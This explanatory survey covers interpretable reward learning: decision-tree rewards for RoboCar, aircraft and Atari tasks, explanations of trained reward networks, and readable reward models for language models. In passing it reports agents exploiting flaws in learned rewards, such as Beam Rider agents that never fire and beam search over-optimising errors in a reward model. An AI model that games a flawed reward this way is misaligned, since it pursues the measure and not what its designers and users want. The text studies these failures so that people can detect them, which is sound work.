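The tree's first two tests sensibly gave the highest reward within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller one within 5.84. The tests below them penalised leaving a central corridor, between −1.64 and 1.68 in vertical position, and rewarded facing away from the goal while inside the corridor. The corridor rule came from the starting position, which made goals on the right easier to reach. Most successful runs in the data were therefore nearly straight lines, so the tree rewarded moving in a straight line as well as reaching the goal.

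The tree also helped explain how the agent learned. By episode 50 the agent was avoiding the penalised regions, which left it little reason to explore. Late in training, two episodes ranked in the top 10% by learned reward, although the car reached the goal in one and drove straight ahead with the goal behind it in the other. Bewley and Lecue say a different starting position or better-balanced data would have prevented the corridor rule. However, they read the tree after the policies had visibly failed, so it gave no advance warning of the problem.

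The maze tree had a simpler fault. It gave a large reward to the entire upper third of the maze, because most runs that got that far went on to the food. As a result, the agent often stopped before reaching the food. In another run, in which a program supplied labels throughout training, the tree put the boundaries of the region with the highest reward at 7.95 and 8.06. The food's true boundaries were both 8. A reader can therefore use a tree to confirm that a reward is right as well as to find errors.

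Omissions from a tree are harder to notice. Bewley and colleagues compared their 17-leaf tree for the aircraft Chase task with the true reward, which uses four features. The tree tests all four and includes the altitude limit of 50. But the jet is supposed to stay at a distance of 20, and the tree's lowest distance threshold is 43.3, so it gives the same reward at distances of 5, 20 and 40 if nothing else changes. The researchers suggest that too few preferences tested the difference. They could spot the omission because they had written the true reward, but a pilot reading the tree would have to remember to look for a minimum distance.

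They also found a leaf that contained a single step from one flight, the eighth best of 200. The leaf gave that step credit for the whole flight's quality, even though the jet was more than 73 units from its target. The source of the error was easy to find because the leaf could be traced to one flight.

Some odd-looking rules may be useful. The tree penalises the jet for falling further behind its target, which isn't part of the true reward. The researchers see this as a sign of causal confusion, but they also suggest it may help the agent by shaping the reward. An agent using this tree did slightly better than one using the true reward. A reader can see the rule but would struggle to tell from the tree alone whether it does harm.

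### Differentiable reward trees

The aircraft trees relied on 30 features that people had chosen. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, tried to learn trees from raw inputs, including images, and to fit the whole tree at once. They replaced each yes/no test with a soft one. At test i, an input x goes left with probability:

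pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x · wᵢ + bᵢ))

Here σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. Training sets the weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ, and β controls how sharp the test is. The probability of reaching leaf l, written Pₗ(x), is the product of the probabilities along the path to it.

The leaves come in two types. For a class leaf, the designer lists the possible rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the leaf learns a probability for each. An interpolated leaf needs only a minimum and a maximum, and learns a value between them. If rₗ is the average reward at leaf l, the tree's output is:

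r(x) = Σₗ Pₗ(x) · rₗ

This formula is smooth, so gradient descent can adjust every test and leaf together. Training uses the usual Bradley–Terry loss. After training, one can keep the averaged output or use only the reward of the most probable leaf. With the single-leaf output, a reader can trace each reward to a short series of tests.

Kalra and Brown first tried this on CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. The true reward is 1 for each step on which the pole is within 12° of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre. Their training data came from random behaviour, which usually drops the pole long before the cart nears the position limit. They plotted each of the tree's three tests against cart position and pole angle. Nearly all the decisions depended on the angle, and no test captured the position limit.

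They trained policies on this tree and on other rewards, then ran them from two starting positions. The table gives the average score out of 200:

| Start | Tree, averaged | Tree, single leaf | Neural network | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 | 200.0 |
| At the edge of the track | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 | 172.0 |

Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, because the policy does well in ordinary conditions for the wrong reason. Running the policy from the usual starting position would never have exposed the fault, but they could see it in the tree before they had trained any policy. This is better evidence that readable rewards are useful than the RoboCar case, although they had designed the biased data and knew which fault to expect.

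In the next test, each square of a grid showed a picture of a handwritten digit, and the digit was the reward. With digits from 0 to 3, a tree with four interpolated leaves led to 98% of the best possible return using averaged output and 95% using single-leaf output. A neural network reached 99.5%, and random behaviour reached about 8%. Trees with class leaves reached only 72%, because their single-leaf rewards were always either 0 or 3.

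To interpret the tests, the researchers switched each pixel on and off and mapped the change in routing probability. The first test separated 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s. Another identified 1s by their vertical stroke, and the last distinguished 3s from 0s partly by the cusp in the middle of the 3.

With digits from 0 to 9, they used a deeper tree with 16 leaves. It still led to 97% of the best return with averaged output and 93% with single-leaf output, but they found it hard to tell exactly how the tree sorted the digits. The number of leaves can't be the whole explanation, because the Chase tree was readable with 17. Each test in the digit tree uses a weighted sum of 784 pixels rather than a single named feature, as in "is altitude below 50?"

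The Atari results were more mixed. Kalra and Brown sorted game screens by how likely each test in the tree was to send them left, and compared the screens at the two ends. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the tree rewarded screens with many missing bricks. There was no sign that it detected the ball hitting a brick, which is what the game rewards.

In Beam Rider, one test in the tree gave a reward of 1 to screens where the player seemed about to hit an enemy and 0 to screens where the player had just hit one. The screen flashes yellow both when the player destroys an enemy and when the player loses a life, and the tree appeared to treat both flashes as a loss. Agents trained on these trees moved to one end of the screen, stayed alive and never fired. Agents trained on a neural network from an earlier method, T-REX, did the same. The researchers could see the problem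 in the tree before training an agent, which they could not do with the network.

### Shaped rewards and readable rewards

Some leaves in the Atari trees were never reachable, so Kalra and Brown also trained "balanced" trees, with a penalty that encouraged each test to send inputs left and right equally often. The table gives the mean game score after leaving out the best and worst quarters of the results:

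| Game | Averaged | Single leaf | Balanced, averaged | Balanced, single leaf | T-REX network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 12.8 | 16.6 | 29.3 | 15.0 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 94.9 | 64.1 | 30.2 | 7.6 | 254.9 |

Averaged output did better than single-leaf output in three of the four comparisons, but the ordinary means are evenly split, with each type better in two. Kalra and Brown conclude that averaged output gives the best performance, and suggest that single-leaf rewards may be too sparse for an agent to learn from. But an averaged reward mixes contributions from all the leaves, so nobody can trace it to one series of tests.

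The office robot shows how a reward that is easier to read can be harder to learn from. Suppose a soft tree has two leaves, worth 0 and 1, and sends a step to the better leaf with probability 0.1 at Dock, 0.4 in Corridor and 0.9 at Desk. Averaging the leaf values gives rewards equal to these probabilities, so a robot learning by trial and error gets a higher reward as soon as it moves from Dock to Corridor. Using only the most probable leaf gives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, which are easier to read, but the robot gets no reward until it happens to reach Desk.

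Value iteration doesn't need intermediate rewards, because it carries the reward at Desk back through Corridor to Dock. If sparseness is what hurts single-leaf rewards, the conflict mainly affects problems too large to sweep. On a small problem, one can plan exactly with the readable version. There may still be some loss, since single-leaf output lowered performance by three to four percentage points on the digit grids, where nearly every square gives a reward. That drop probably occurred because the single leaf rounds off differences that the average preserves.

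### Examining a neural network after training

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) argues that readable forms can reduce performance, so it is better to train any kind of reward model and explain it afterwards. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) had already tried three ways of explaining a trained reward model in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. The first measures how much the reward responds to a small change in each input. The second blurs part of an image and records how much the reward changes. These two methods suggest what the network is using, and the third tests this by giving the network situations made by hand.

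Michaud and colleagues tried methods for interpreting a learned reward network on a grid with a goal block in one of two corners. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. The network's output seemed not to depend on where the goal was before the move, although applying this rule requires that information. They guessed that the network instead outputs 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if not. This works because the agent hides the goal when it reaches it.

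The handmade situations supported the guess. The network's output was close to 1 when the researchers deleted the goal, close to 0 when the agent covered one of two goals, and negative when they added many goals. The network had learned from the true reward values, which should be easier than learning from comparisons.

Yet the shortcut did little harm in a new version of the grid with goals in both corners. The network's outputs were very different from the true rewards, but a policy trained on them earned almost the same true return as one trained on the true reward. The network gave an output near 0 for reaching either goal and slightly negative outputs for other steps, so the agent still had a reason to go to a goal. The shortcut would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

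The Atari game Seaquest gave a similar result. The network relied mainly on the score display, and its output became much noisier when the researchers removed the display. A policy trained on the noisy reward still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward, also with the display removed. Michaud and colleagues conclude that these tools can detect when a reward's output will change but not whether the change matters. Doubling every reward changes every output but not the best policy. A tiny change that swaps the two best options can alter the policy completely. They also warn that the tools may create a false sense of security, because they can miss faults.

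Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, try to remove some of the harmless differences between reward functions before a person inspects the reward. They take a finished reward, add potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and search for the potentials that make the result simplest. "Simplest" can mean sparse, with rewards close to zero on most transitions, or smooth, with little change from one step to the next.

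This worked well when shaping had been added to a simple reward. Jenner and Gleave added random potentials to a reward at one goal square on a 10 × 10 grid, and the method recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from simulated preferences were much messier. Processing tended to make the goal square stand out a little more, but the researchers didn't find the rewards easy to understand before or after it. In the mountain car task, processing made the learned rewards clearly simpler but left them noisy. Jenner and Gleave think this noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards, since their method had removed most of the complexity when it came only from shaping.

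The simplest version of a reward may not be the true one. In the errand where all four true rewards are −1, the sparsest equivalent table without discounting is the table of optimal advantages, which has 0 for each move and −1 for each wait. The smoothness rule would not change the true table, because its entries are already equal. Jenner and Gleave recommend showing several versions, which here would reveal that the zeros are only a convention.

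They also caution that shaping can make a reward easier or harder for a learning algorithm to optimise, so a policy trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the simplified version that a person has read.

### What the reader has to know already

In most of these cases, the researchers had the true reward when they looked for faults. People who need to learn a reward from preferences usually don't. Some of the faults would be obvious without it. Anyone who read the RoboCar tree would question a reward for facing away from the goal, and anyone who has played Beam Rider knows that destroying an enemy is good. A reader who thought about the ends of the track would notice the missing position limit in CartPole. The missing distance of 20 in the Chase task would be harder to spot, because preferences are supposed to supply that kind of detail.

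A fairer test would give readers a mixture of sound and faulty rewards, without telling them which were which, and count the faults they found and the false alarms they raised. It would also help if readers wrote down what they expected before looking at each reward.

### From rewards to behaviour

Even someone who reads a reward perfectly needs to know the dynamics to predict what an agent will do. The CartPole tree ignores the cart's position, and whether this matters depends on where the cart starts and how it moves. The office robot's small positive rewards for moving did no harm until the doors began to stick. On a small problem, a reader who knows the dynamics can run value iteration on the reward and check every state for surprises, including states that the agent rarely visits.

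Learning a policy by trial and error adds another source of error. In the game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes how agents can learn to run right rather than to get the coin. Tien and colleagues point out that this can happen even with a perfect reward. Reading the reward would not reveal this error, because it is in the policy.

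Michaud and colleagues still expect goals to be easier to understand than the behaviour that achieves them. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can predict where the car will end up but not which turns it will take. That is a good reason to read rewards, especially if agents become more capable while human goals stay about as complicated as they are now. But the prediction works only if the driver is competent and wants to reach the airport.

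### Whether people understand the explanations

The researchers who diagnosed these trees and networks were experts in reward learning. Other readers may do less well, and a few experiments have tested how much they understand. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes three ways to present a reward made of weighted features: showing every feature and weight, showing only some of them, or combining several features into a broader concept, called an abstraction.

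In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah tested a wide range of reward explanations on human participants. Rewards with more features led to more mental effort and poorer understanding. Giving people the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity, which supports the case for readable rewards, but showing all or nearly all of the information was associated with more mental effort. Abstractions supported understanding better than anything except direct information, and for complex rewards they were associated with less effort.

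Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, looked for a way to generate abstractions automatically. Let X be the original features, Z the group that an explanation puts them in, and Y the reward. Their method chooses the groups that maximise:

I(Y; Z) − β · I(X; Z)

The first term measures how many bits of information the groups preserve about the reward, and the second measures how many they preserve about the original features, which is the explanation's complexity. A larger β gives a simpler explanation.

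The robot's reward table shows the trade-off. If its five entries are equally likely, three ways of grouping them give:

| Groups | Complexity | Largest error in a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate entries | 2.32 bits | 0 |
| Moving, waiting, staying at Desk | 1.52 bits | 0 |
| Staying at Desk, everything else | 0.72 bits | 0.5 |

Merging the five groups into three loses no information about the rewards, because both moves have the same reward and so do both kinds of waiting. Merging them into two gives moving and waiting a shared average of −0.5, which hides the penalty for moving. The robot's two-leaf reward tree grouped them the same way.

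Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities match what people experience in two tasks, one about moving around a grid and the other about collecting coloured samples. In both, people reported more effort when explanations were more complex, and understood the reward's features less well when the reward had larger errors. A second measure of understanding, based on policies, was linked to reward error only in the grid task. The researchers note that the colour task used more complicated pictures, and warn that a good abstraction still needs a clear display.

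People may also need to see more than the reward. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), 124 participants tried to understand an agent playing a simple strategy game. Some saw maps of what the agent was attending to, some saw bars showing how much future reward of each type it predicted, some saw both and some saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. The bars alone weren't enough, even though predicted future rewards are closer to the values that value iteration computes than to the entries of a reward table.

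## Reward models for language models

Today, the main use of learning rewards from preferences is to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model to score answers so that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts the annotators' choices from the scores. The reward model is usually a large language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

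### One step or one token at a time

The usual reward model scores a complete answer. The prompt is then the state, the whole answer is one action, and the episode ends. Nothing follows the action, so value iteration reduces to:

V₁(prompt) = max over answers of r(prompt, answer)

The remaining step is to find the answer with the highest reward, which nobody can do exactly because there are too many possible answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible answers of 100 tokens. Developers instead sample a few answers and keep the one with the highest reward, or use policy optimisation to make high-scoring answers more likely.

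Treating each token as an action makes the problem sequential again. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and choosing a token adds it to the end. The dynamics are therefore known exactly, an assumption Dueling Posterior Sampling could not make. But each possible text is a state, so there are again about 10⁵⁰⁰ states for each prompt.

Value iteration saved the office robot's planner work because different trajectories pass through the same places. When a language model writes an answer, each state contains everything written so far, so only one route leads to it. A full sweep would have to visit every possible answer, so it would save no work compared with scoring them all.

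### Knox and colleagues on what the score means

A conversation has a second kind of sequence, in which the user and the model take turns. Knox and colleagues point out that developers usually train the model to give the reply with the highest score and ignore the effects on later turns, which amounts to setting the discount factor to zero. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward. The comparisons cannot be used to estimate a better discount factor, because each one covers a single reply and discounting affects only later replies.

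Suppose a user asks when a shop opens, and the shop has two branches with different hours. A right answer has a reward of 10, a wrong one has a reward of 0, and either ends the conversation. Asking which branch the user means has a reward of −1 because it delays the answer, but it lets the model answer correctly on the next turn.

| Reply | Expected immediate reward | Expected total | Optimal advantage |
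|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the branch | 5 | 5 | −4 |
| Ask which branch | −1 | 9 | 0 |

A model that maximises immediate reward will guess when it should ask, whereas one that maximises the optimal advantage will ask. Knox and colleagues therefore argue that the reward model's scores are better interpreted as optimal advantages, which a language model can maximise one reply at a time without planning. This interpretation doesn't require developers to change their code.

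The argument assumes that annotators judge by regret, but the evidence for that comes from a delivery game, not from conversations. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports weak evidence against this assumption. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot replies, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised a reply's predicted chance of winning by 7 percentage points. Annotators judging by immediate reward would show the same preference in the shop example, though many of the clarifying questions in HH-RLHF may have been unnecessary.

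If the conversation ends after one answer, the comparisons can't show whether the scores are rewards or advantages. The advantage is then the reward minus the best reward available for that prompt. This subtracts the same amount from every answer to the prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. Scores therefore can't be reliably compared across prompts. For example, people did not necessarily like a poem that scores 3 more than tax advice that scores 1.

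### Token values in a directly trained model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model trained this way still encodes rewards and values for individual tokens.

They start from the usual training objective, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model before preference training. Let β set the size of the penalty, and let V(s) be the best expected total from text s onwards, including the penalty. The optimal policy π* then chooses token a with probability

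π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp([r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)] / β)

where π_ref is the reference model and s′ is the text with the token added. Taking logarithms gives:

β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

We can calculate the left side for every token from the two models' probabilities alone. The right side is the token's reward plus potential-based shaping, with V as the potential. If we add up the right side over an answer, the values in the middle cancel and the value at the end is zero, which leaves the answer's total reward minus V(prompt). Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so V(prompt) cancels too. We can therefore put the summed log-ratios into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model on it, without learning a separate reward.

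The values are in the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into token probabilities. This conversion has the same mathematical form as the optimal policy, so Rafailov and colleagues interpret each logit as the long-term value of choosing its token. But adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the logits determine only the relative values of the possible next tokens at each point in a text.

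For a small example, suppose that a user asks whether to negotiate a job offer and that replies have two tokens. The reference model chooses evenly between two options each time. Only "Try negotiating" has any reward, 2 points on its second token, and β is 1. An ideally trained model gives these log-ratios:

| Reply | Token rewards | First log-ratio | Second log-ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
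| Try negotiating | 0, 2 | +0.48 | +0.57 | +1.05 |
| Try waiting | 0, 0 | +0.48 | −1.43 | −0.95 |
| Don't negotiate | 0, 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |

The totals correctly put the first reply 2 above the others, but the entries for single tokens are not rewards. "Try" and "Don't" both have a reward of zero, yet "Try" gets +0.48 because it leaves a good reply possible, and "Don't" gets −0.95 because it rules one out. More comparisons of complete answers would not help, because they cannot detect shaping. The tokens with the largest log-ratios show where an answer's prospects changed, which may not be where its merits or faults are.

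Rafailov and colleagues call these log-ratios an optimal advantage, which makes their account similar to that of Knox and colleagues. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes the connection explicit by deriving that the token-level Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to the regret preference model. Unlike the robot's advantages, the log-ratios can be positive, because they measure change relative to a reference model.

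Any language model, even one never trained on preferences, is optimal for some token reward, so the existence of such a reward doesn't show that the reward matches what people want. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) also notes that comparing whole answers does not model preferences between unfinished ones, though those are the preferences that a token-by-token reading describes.

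Rafailov and colleagues tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratios changed mainly at the erroneous tokens. This is encouraging, but they present it as a qualitative example and call for a larger study.

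Rafailov and colleagues also tried beam search, which extends several promising partial answers at once and keeps the most probable. In their theory, this amounts to searching for high reward, so it is a crude substitute for the sweep of value iteration, which is impossible here. Keeping five partial answers raised by 10 to 15% the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to human-preferred ones. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the rate fell. They see this as a sign of over-optimisation, in which a stronger search exploits errors in the learned reward.

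### Named scores with learned weights

Reward models have billions of weights that nobody can read, however developers train them. Some attempts to fix this use a readable part to compute the score, so a reader can check and change the last step of the arithmetic. In others, the readable part only describes the score. Such a description can be wrong without affecting the score, so it needs separate evidence that it is accurate.

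ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced, computes its score from 19 named qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They took an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters and fitted a linear layer to predict people's or AI systems' ratings of each quality. A second network, the gate, reads the prompt and outputs 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is:

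R = g₁(prompt) · r′₁ + … + g₁₉(prompt) · r′₁₉

The weights vary with the prompt because safety, for instance, matters more for a dangerous request than for a maths problem. Most of the 19 ratings also rose with length, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity

They chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. This removes the overall tendency to reward length, but the model may still score long answers higher for particular kinds of prompt. The correction also means the component labelled "helpfulness" is no longer a plain prediction of helpfulness.

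ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better answer higher. The Bradley–Terry model it was built on scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. Readability did not lower accuracy here, but the gain over the Bradley–Terry model may have come from the detailed ratings ArmoRM also learned from, which plain comparisons leave out, rather than from readability.

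The model computes its result from the named scores, so a reader could see that most of a high score came from one quality and object. The named scores don't explain how they were produced or weighted, because an 8-billion-parameter network produces them and a gate with about six million weights of its own sets how much each one counts. The rewards learned for the firefighters' values had the same limitation.

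Labelling a reward model's outputs doesn't seem to simplify its internal computation either. *reward-lens* (2026) traced how the preference between two answers builds up through the layers of ArmoRM and of Skywork, a reward model with a single score. In Skywork, the difference between the answers' scores consistently reached half its final size by about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, it reached that point earlier on average but at much more variable depths, which *reward-lens* attributes to the model's many objectives.

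### Sparse features inside the model

ArmoRM needs people to choose the qualities in advance and collect ratings for each. A sparse autoencoder instead learns features from the model's own activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. It converts each list of activations into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, from which it can approximately reconstruct the activations. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

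Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the reward out of such features. They train the autoencoder on activations halfway through a language model, discard the later layers and put a linear reward on top:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i at the last token of the answer. They then fit the weights and the remaining layers of the language model to 80,000 comparisons. For a model with 4,096 activations per layer, there are 65,536 features, and at most 192 are active for any one answer.

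This reward is also linear in named features, but a machine finds and names them. GPT-4o wrote each description after reading texts that activated the feature. One feature, described as calculations and programming, has a weight of +0.0008, and another, described as harmful actions and advice, has a weight of −0.0009. A reader can list the active features behind a score and see how much each contributed. However, nobody could survey all 65,536 weights, and tracing a weight back to particular preferences is as hard as in any network.

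The feature descriptions can also mislead, even when the sum is exactly right. For example, the texts behind a feature labelled "ethical considerations" include a routine offer to answer further questions, and those behind "derogatory and offensive" include advice to live frugally and use aliases. GPT-4o could describe only some of the features because many were rarely active.

To test whether they could edit the reward, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safety. The scores of safe answers to safety-related prompts rose, and other scores barely moved. In a linear reward, changing a weight can affect only answers that activate the feature, so the test mainly shows that this feature is fairly specific to safe answers. They did not train a language model on the edited reward, so it is unclear whether the model's behaviour would change as intended.

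Accuracy was again competitive, with the largest version scoring 73.6 on RewardBench 2 against 71.8 for a conventional Skywork model. Replacing the trained autoencoder with random starting weights lowered the score to 68.4, so the trained features help with prediction, whether or not their names are accurate.

*SAFER* (2025) instead applies a sparse autoencoder to a finished reward model and looks for features related to safety. These features describe a score that the original network still computes, but they can be useful. *SAFER* tests them by using them to corrupt or clean the preference data. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a small preference model from a few prominent features. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, only four of its ten most prominent features related directly to judging whether a statement was correct. The other six may be useful signals or accidental correlates, and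 the labels alone don't show which.

### Principles inferred from preferences

People usually explain their preferences in sentences, so another approach is to infer written principles from the comparisons. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do this in five steps:

1. A language model reads each comparison and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
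2. A clustering algorithm groups similar principles.
3. The method keeps one principle from each group.
4. The language model applies each principle to the comparisons, and the method counts how often it gives the annotator's answer.
5. The method discards principles that rarely apply or don't help, and keeps the best few as a "constitution".

Researchers test a constitution by having a language model use its principles to judge new pairs of answers. Ordinary preferences make a poor test because language models already reflect them. On human comparisons from the AlpacaEval dataset, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators about as well without a constitution as with one. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels and inferred a constitution from half of the 648 comparisons. On the other half, GPT-4o agreed with 61% of the reversed labels with the constitution and 34% without it.

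The principles clearly influence the judgement, but the model acting as judge still has to interpret them. In a smaller version of the reversed test, GPT-3.5-Turbo used constitutions that GPT-4o had written and did no better than chance. The same sentences led to different preferences depending on which model applied them. A person who reads the constitution therefore sees the judge's instructions but not how the judge interprets them.

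Findeis and colleagues add that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and that a principle can match annotators' choices without having been their reason. Numeric reward functions have the same identifiability problem. They still consider such principles useful for finding biases. For example, "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" agreed with annotators in about 57% of the relevant comparisons in two large datasets. Annotators probably weren't trying to reward padding, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to reward it.

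Movva and colleagues combine written descriptions with sparse features. Their method represents each answer as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small sparse autoencoder then learns 32 features, each a recurring kind of difference between answers, with about four active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature, and the method keeps only descriptions that predict the feature's activity on new pairs. A logistic regression then estimates how each feature affects an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

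The regression is itself a small readable preference model, and it captures a good part of what can be predicted. Averaged over seven datasets, it scored 0.672 on a measure where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1, while a conventional reward model scored 0.766. The regression describes the data that a reward model would learn from, not how the conventional reward model computes its scores.

Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points on LMArena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. Inverse Constitutional AI had missed this preference against refusals. The strongest examples were correct refusals of harmful requests that had lost to unsafe answers. When the researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 such comparisons and retrained a conventional reward model, its accuracy on safety questions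 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), and its other scores did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the description of the preference matched something the opaque model was learning, even though the description played no part in computing the model's rewards.

Other features need more interpretation. In one dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although most of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues examined the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model might still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability where they are relevant, which would be another case of causal confusion.

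*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) lets people see, after each choice, what a model has inferred about their preferences and correct it. A language model proposes reasons for choosing each option, condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth, and helps to match each dimension to a direction in the numerical representation of the options. A person's preference model is a short list of weights on these dimensions, so its predictions are computed from weights that people can read.

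In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, restricting the model to the named dimensions improved its predictions of new choices, and people's corrections improved them further. Chatbot answers look harder, because the dimensions covered only about 6% of the variation between them, compared with 14 to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Much of the missing variation may be irrelevant to anyone's preferences, but neither experiment with people included chatbot answers, so we can't tell from them how much of it matters.
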